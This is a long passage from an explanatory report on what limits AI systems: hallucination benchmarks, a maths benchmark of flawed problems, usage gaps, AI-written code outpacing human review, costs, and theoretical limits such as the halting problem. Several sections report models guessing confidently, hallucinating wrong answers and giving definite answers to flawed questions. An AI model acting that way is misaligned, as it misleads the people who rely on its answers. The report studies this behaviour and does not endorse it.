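| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 (late 2026) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model in April, but Artificial Analysis ranked it third on net score because it guessed often. Fable 5.1 is now the most accurate, but its net score of 46 is below Gemini 4 Carbon's 54, the highest of any model.

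Carbon's result is good evidence that a current model can tell which questions it is likely to get wrong. Of its answers that were clearly right or wrong, about 93% were right. If it had skipped questions at random, this would mean it could have answered about 93% of the whole test correctly, far more than any other model. It must therefore have skipped mostly questions it would have got wrong.

Fable may rank its answers by confidence as well as Carbon does but answer at a lower confidence level, so its result does not show that it is worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers could check this by repeating the test with several stated values of t. If the penalty had been 3 points instead of 1, the same answers would have earned Carbon about 45 and Fable about 2, but Fable might have skipped more questions if the prompt had stated the higher penalty.

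The hallucination rate is calculated only over the questions a model did not get right. Fable's 69% means that it gave wrong answers to 69% of those questions, or 22% of all questions. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the new version, at 4%, but it can have answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly, because its net score is not among the top three.

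Benchmark scoring cannot fully explain why models guess, because models from different companies face the same benchmarks but guess at very different rates. In the first round, Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% of questions correctly, nearly as many as GPT-5, and gave wrong answers to about half of the questions it did not get right. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model a few days later, had a hallucination rate of 88%.

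Some benchmark scoring has changed as Kalai and colleagues wanted. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience now makes up 10% of the company's main index of AI models, and avoiding hallucinations another 5%. Given Carbon's results, answering one more question would raise this part of the index only if the chance of being right exceeded about 58%. But another 10% of the index comes from a version of Humanity's Last Exam that still gives no credit for "I don't know". The company also runs a benchmark of legal work in which a document with a serious hallucination scores zero, even if it meets every other requirement.

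### Problems with no answer

A model may also have to recognise that nobody could answer the question as written. *SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this in May with a collection of new mathematics problems, made up of 340 sound problems at graduate or research level and 99 flawed ones, which contradict themselves, leave out an assumption or have more than one answer. The flawed problems are submissions that reviewers had rejected, although The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* calls the flaws intentional. To get credit for a flawed problem, a model has to say what is wrong with it. It fails if it gives a definite answer or refuses without a mathematical reason.

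The table shows average scores over three attempts, and the share of flawed problems that each model diagnosed at least once.

| Model | Sound problems solved | Flaws found, average | Flaws found at least once in three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.4% | 41.4% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 43.1% | 61.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.4% | 26.6% | 33.3% |
| GLM-5 | 9.6% | 49.5% | 73.7% |
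| Qwen3-235B | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.1% |

No model found more than half of the flaws on average. GLM-5 came closest, though it solved fewer than a tenth of the sound problems. It found nearly three quarters of the flaws at least once, so it could recognise many flaws that it did not find reliably.

More computation helped a model solve problems but did not help it find flaws in them. Son and colleagues ran the open model GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, at high effort, and at high effort with a text limit five times as long. The share of sound problems it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 18.5% to 26.5% and then 29.7%. The share of flaws it found went from 60.6% to 52.5% and then 55.6%, though the fall may be due to chance because there were only 99 flawed problems.

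Larger models don't consistently find more flaws. Among the standard Qwen3 models, the share of flaws found rose from 5% with 8 billion weights to 28% with 32 billion, but was only 5% for the later, larger Qwen3-235B. Differences in training therefore seem to matter more than size. Reasoning models probably miss flaws because companies train them mainly on problems that have an answer, which gives them no reward for objecting to the question. Son and colleagues similarly describe finding flaws as a goal that current models do not directly address.

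Son and colleagues did not test people on the flawed problems, so it is hard to say how badly the models did. Contributors had to submit a full solution and a final answer with every problem, so those who wrote the flawed ones had presumably missed the flaws too. The scores also leave out how often each model objected to a sound problem, which would show how well it could tell the two kinds apart. A model that called every problem flawed would do very well on the 99 flawed problems and solve none of the 340 sound ones, and a model that did this only sometimes might look more careful than it was.

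These models are also older than GPT-6 Astra and its current rivals, which are much better at mathematics. The newer models are not necessarily better at finding flaws, since the two abilities were not correlated in May.

The strong claim covers only clearly described tasks, so the flawed problems are not strictly counterexamples to it. But people's ideas often contain contradictions or gaps that they haven't noticed. If someone asks for a budget that meets five conditions and no budget can meet them all, they need to be told. A system that returns a convincing spreadsheet anyway does more harm than one that fails openly.

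### What checking removes and what it leaves

A model with a search tool can look up a rare fact, such as a birthday, that it did not see in training, so AA-Omniscience, which forbids search, overstates how often a system with web access will invent such facts. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations. However, the usual scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing, and search doesn't prevent calculation errors. Jackson and colleagues point out that a poorly calibrated model may rely on its memory when it should search, and that one with little knowledge may not understand an acronym well enough to search for the right thing.

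A program that tests each answer is more reliable than the model's own confidence, but its errors matter most when the model is usually wrong. Suppose that a model is right with probability p, and that the checker accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. Then:

- share of accepted answers that are right = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts, and a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, about 84% of the accepted answers are right. If the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers, the share drops to about 34%. Letting the model try again until the checker accepts something does not improve these figures. Even checkers written for a benchmark can accept wrong answers. SWE-bench Pro, for example, has lenient tests that pass incomplete fixes.

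Formal proof in a language such as Lean brings b very close to zero because it rules out invalid steps hidden in a long argument, the kind of error a human reader is most likely to miss. A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question, as with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

Formal proof can help detect flawed questions, but only if someone uses it for that purpose. Writing a problem in Lean forces the author to state every assumption, which often exposes a missing one. Contradictory assumptions are more dangerous, because anything can be proved from them. If a problem describes a whole number greater than 10 and less than 5, Lean will accept a proof that the number is 7 and another that it is 8. It will also accept a proof that the conditions contradict each other, which would reveal the flaw, but a person or a model has to think to look for one.

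## What holds systems back besides the ideas people bring to them?

Even a system that answers correctly and flags its doubtful answers is useful only if people give it work. The unused-capability claim is that people ask much less of current systems than the systems could handle. The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI, which can see how people use ChatGPT.

### What people leave unused

OpenAI found that power users use seven times as much "thinking power" as typical users. It counted the reasoning tokens that ChatGPT produced for people on the same paid plan and compared the user at the 95th percentile with the median user. Power users requested almost three times as much reasoning per message, so they probably also sent more than twice as many messages. The average OpenAI employee used 15 times as much reasoning as the median user on that plan.

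Everyone on the plan had the same tools at the same price, so lack of access cannot explain the gap. Of the business users who are active every month, 14% have never used the reasoning tool and 12% have never used search.

People also find uses for a model that its developers did not foresee. OpenAI says in its January essay that it was shocked by how creatively people used ChatGPT after its launch. Fleurique Franke, a Dutch doctor whose two clinics serve about 4,300 patients, set up versions of ChatGPT that draft replies to patients from national guidelines. She checks and personalises the drafts, which saves her an estimated third of her time. Changing a model's settings can also reveal unused ability. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games this way, without changing the model itself.

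OpenAI's usage figures show that demand differs greatly among people with the same tools, but not how much more the tools could do for the median user. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its report that the measure does not capture the tools' true ceiling. Someone who gets good answers to short questions may not need more reasoning, and someone else may use a lot of it on a problem that the model never solves.

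OpenAI also cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. But people whose work suits AI are more likely both to use those features and to save time. heise online adds that heavier use would mainly benefit OpenAI, which the company's report does not mention.

People may leave AI idle more for lack of need or motivation than for lack of ideas. In *Human Bottlenecks*, Borretti (2026) argues that people imagine plenty of uses for AI that they don't really need. Those who want an AI to write flashcards typically don't use flashcards, and those who dream of a perfect AI tutor often lack the motivation to study. If he is right, having more ideas would not lead people to use AI much more.

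### More code than people can review

A software company's attempt to double its output provides better evidence because it shows what happened when the same people used AI more. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their number of merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it is merged. The company did not limit what engineers could spend on AI.

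*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 active for at least three months, the average number of pull requests per month more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

AI probably did not cause all of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and used developers whose AI use did not change to account for other changes at the company. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The estimated average gain over the whole period after a developer started ranges from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method.

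Developers' output rose by only about 12% when they started using AI, but it had roughly doubled after nine months. This fits the claim that people at first use only part of what AI can do. If practice caused the later gains, though, the developers had lacked skill rather than ideas. Better models may also have contributed, since three new ones came out during the study and He and colleagues could not separate their effect from that of practice.

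The extra code also needed checking. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, so the number without any human review rose roughly ninefold. The share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work, and their coverage rose from about 19% to 84%.

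The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But such measures miss unnoticed faults and code that will be hard to maintain, and the number of pull requests does not measure how useful the new code was.

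Public software projects also get too little scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted pull requests were closed without explicit review.

### From code to products

Writing code is an early step in making software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the gain from AI remains after the later steps. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one with a similarly active developer from a year earlier.

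Developers who had adopted all three generations of AI tools made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes to the code) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases. The comparison between 180% and 30% is slightly unfair because only the first figure includes agents that work on their own. According to Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the researchers calculated no effect on releases for these agents because they cannot publish software directly. Without the agents, commits increased by 140%, still far more than releases.

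Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before it with human work. In a simple version with one stage, A is the amount of code that arrives, H is the human work of reviewing and releasing it, and both start at 1:

- output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, the researchers' estimate of how easily AI's output can replace human work. An elasticity of zero would mean the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If AI doubles the amount of code and human work stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even with unlimited code, output could rise by only 26%, because the first term shrinks to zero and the second does not change. The equal weights of one half are for illustration, but other weights also produce a ceiling. To get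 past it, the company would have to increase H, for example by moving people from writing code to reviewing it.

Besides human bottlenecks, another possible explanation is that some of the extra code may not have been worth releasing. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps in four large marketplaces had risen since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps during the apps' first three months had not. A shortage of good ideas could produce this result, since easier programming doesn't help if nobody wants the product. Poor quality or the time people need to discover new apps could also produce it. The data cannot distinguish between these causes.

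### What a result costs

Someone with a good idea may also be unable to pay for the computing it requires. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. Each additional pull request cost about $37 if AI caused the whole increase in output since early 2025, or about $61 if AI multiplied output by 1.46. These figures exclude engineers' and reviewers' time.

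The $856 is about 43 times the $20 monthly price of ChatGPT Plus, though an employer may consider it a small addition to an engineer's salary. OpenAI notes that even $20 is a larger share of income in poorer countries.

The price of a new mathematical result depends heavily on whether it includes failed attempts. According to Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI said the tokens an internal version of GPT-6 Astra needed to solve ten open problems would cost roughly $2,000. That is $200 per problem, about as much as ten routine pull requests. It is unclear whether the $2,000 covers problems the model failed to solve, and it leaves out the work of the people who helped prepare the manuscripts.

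If attempts at similar problems cost about the same, the average price of a success is:

- cost per success = cost per attempt / chance of success

Adamczewski and Bloom set a limit of $300 for each of 68 Erdős conjectures, and Astra solved two, so each solution cost at most $10,200. That figure rises to about $44,000 when the later attempts are included.

An AI company can spread the cost of failures over thousands of problems and announce the successes, but a person who cares about one particular conjecture might pay for many attempts without getting a proof.

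### Waiting for the outside world

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei listed five factors that would limit even a system smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. For example, money and good ideas do not make cells grow faster. The table gives his examples and what he thinks might help.

| Limit | Example | What might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
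| Speed of the outside world | Animal experiments can take months, and human ones years | Laboratory methods that replace live animals |
| Missing data | Particle physicists have many theories but too little data to choose between them | A bigger particle accelerator |
| Inherent complexity | The motion of three bodies under gravity is usually chaotic | Better tools in biology, but little for chaotic systems |
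| Human constraints | The law requires clinical trials for new drugs | More efficient trials |
| Physical law | Nothing can travel faster than light | Nothing |

Waiting limits how much faster thinking can speed up a project:

- total time = waiting time + thinking time / speed-up

Suppose researchers take ten years to develop a drug, spending eight years waiting for experiments and trials and two years thinking. A system that thinks 100 times as fast would reduce the total to 8.02 years. Running many copies of the system helps when experiments can run in parallel, but not when each one depends on the result of the last. Five successive experiments of four months each take 20 months no matter how many copies are available.

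Missing data can also hold systems back in long-studied subjects. *E. coli* is the most widely studied microbe, but nobody knows what hundreds of its genes do, according to Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*. A system that had read every paper on *E. coli* might be able to suggest what one of these genes does, but somebody would have to test the suggestion in a laboratory.

### Tasks that no system can do

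Some tasks will remain impossible however good the models become. One is to write a program that determines, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt or run forever. The proof goes back to work by Alan Turing in 1936. Suppose that somebody had such a program and called it H. They could then use H to build another program, D, which takes the text of any program P and does the following:

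- It uses H to find out whether P halts when P's own text is the input.
- If H's answer is that P halts, D runs forever.
- If H's answer is that P runs forever, D halts.

When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H's answer is that D halts, and it halts if H's answer is that D runs forever. H is wrong in both cases, so no program can do what H is supposed to do.

This argument also applies to larger models, because a model running on a computer is itself a program. A model can still determine whether many particular programs halt, and return "unknown" for the rest.

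The result also limits automatic checking. A checker that could tell whether any given program will ever delete a file would solve the halting problem, because someone could add a delete command to the end of any program that otherwise deletes nothing. The new program would delete a file only if the original halted. In practice, programmers can avoid the problem by writing code simple enough to analyse, or by supplying a proof with it.

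Long-range forecasts of chaotic systems run into a different limit. In such a system, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If d is the initial error, D is the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful, and λ is the rate of growth:

- error after time t = d × e^(λt)
- length of a useful forecast = ln(D/d) / λ

Measuring 1,000 times more precisely divides d by 1,000, which extends the forecast by ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ. For example, if errors in a weather forecast double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day, and the improvement adds 20 days. Adding another 20 days would require measurements 1,000 times more precise than those. Extending the original forecast by a year would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times as precise. In the real atmosphere, better measurements extend the forecast by even less, because errors in small features such as gusts grow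 faster than errors in large storms.

A better model cannot predict details of the future that depend on differences too small for anyone to have measured. It can still improve forecasts that are poor for other reasons, such as mistakes in the equations or too little computing power. It can also predict averages, such as how much rain a city usually gets in June, and correct a forecast as new measurements arrive.

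Both tasks are easy to describe, so they refute the strong claim taken literally. But people cannot do them either. Anyone with a method for deciding whether any given program halts could write it down as a set of rules, and those rules would be a program. The tasks therefore don't refute the more interesting version of the claim, which is about work that a person could do at a computer.

### Which limits better systems could loosen

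More capable systems will probably ease most of the practical limits, including checking, since newer tools already seem to help with more than writing code. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete, the oldest kind of AI tool they studied, increased releases by 10%, and that agents working alongside the developer added another 20%. Eastwood reports that the researchers expect better AI to ease the remaining bottlenecks. How far automated reviewers can replace people depends partly on whether they catch the code-writing model's mistakes, and a reviewer based on the same model may share its misunderstandings.

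Cheaper tokens would make cost less of a limit, but people may respond by using more of them. At He and colleagues' software company, spending on Claude Code per pull request rose more than tenfold in nine months. A higher success rate would also make hard problems cheaper to solve. If each attempt costs $300, raising the chance of success from 3% to 30% cuts the average cost of a solution from $10,000 to $1,000.

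Science would benefit most if AI systems could find better ways to experiment. Amodei thinks more talented researchers could discover new tools and techniques at least ten times as often. His best example is CRISPR, a method of editing genes. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes in general. In that case, a missing idea had held people back, and a system that could supply such ideas would save years.

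Amodei expects factors other than intelligence to limit how much a smarter system can achieve. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of his essay, doubts that anyone can be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks. This is a good reason not to treat slow experiments or missing data as permanent limits, but they still limit what a person can do with an AI system today.

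Human constraints may loosen more slowly, because removing them requires agreement as well as ability. An AI system could design a shorter clinical trial, but regulators would have to accept it and patients would have to take part. People also have good reasons to keep some constraints. A five-year trial can reveal harm that appears only in the fifth year, so a regulator may prefer to wait for the results.
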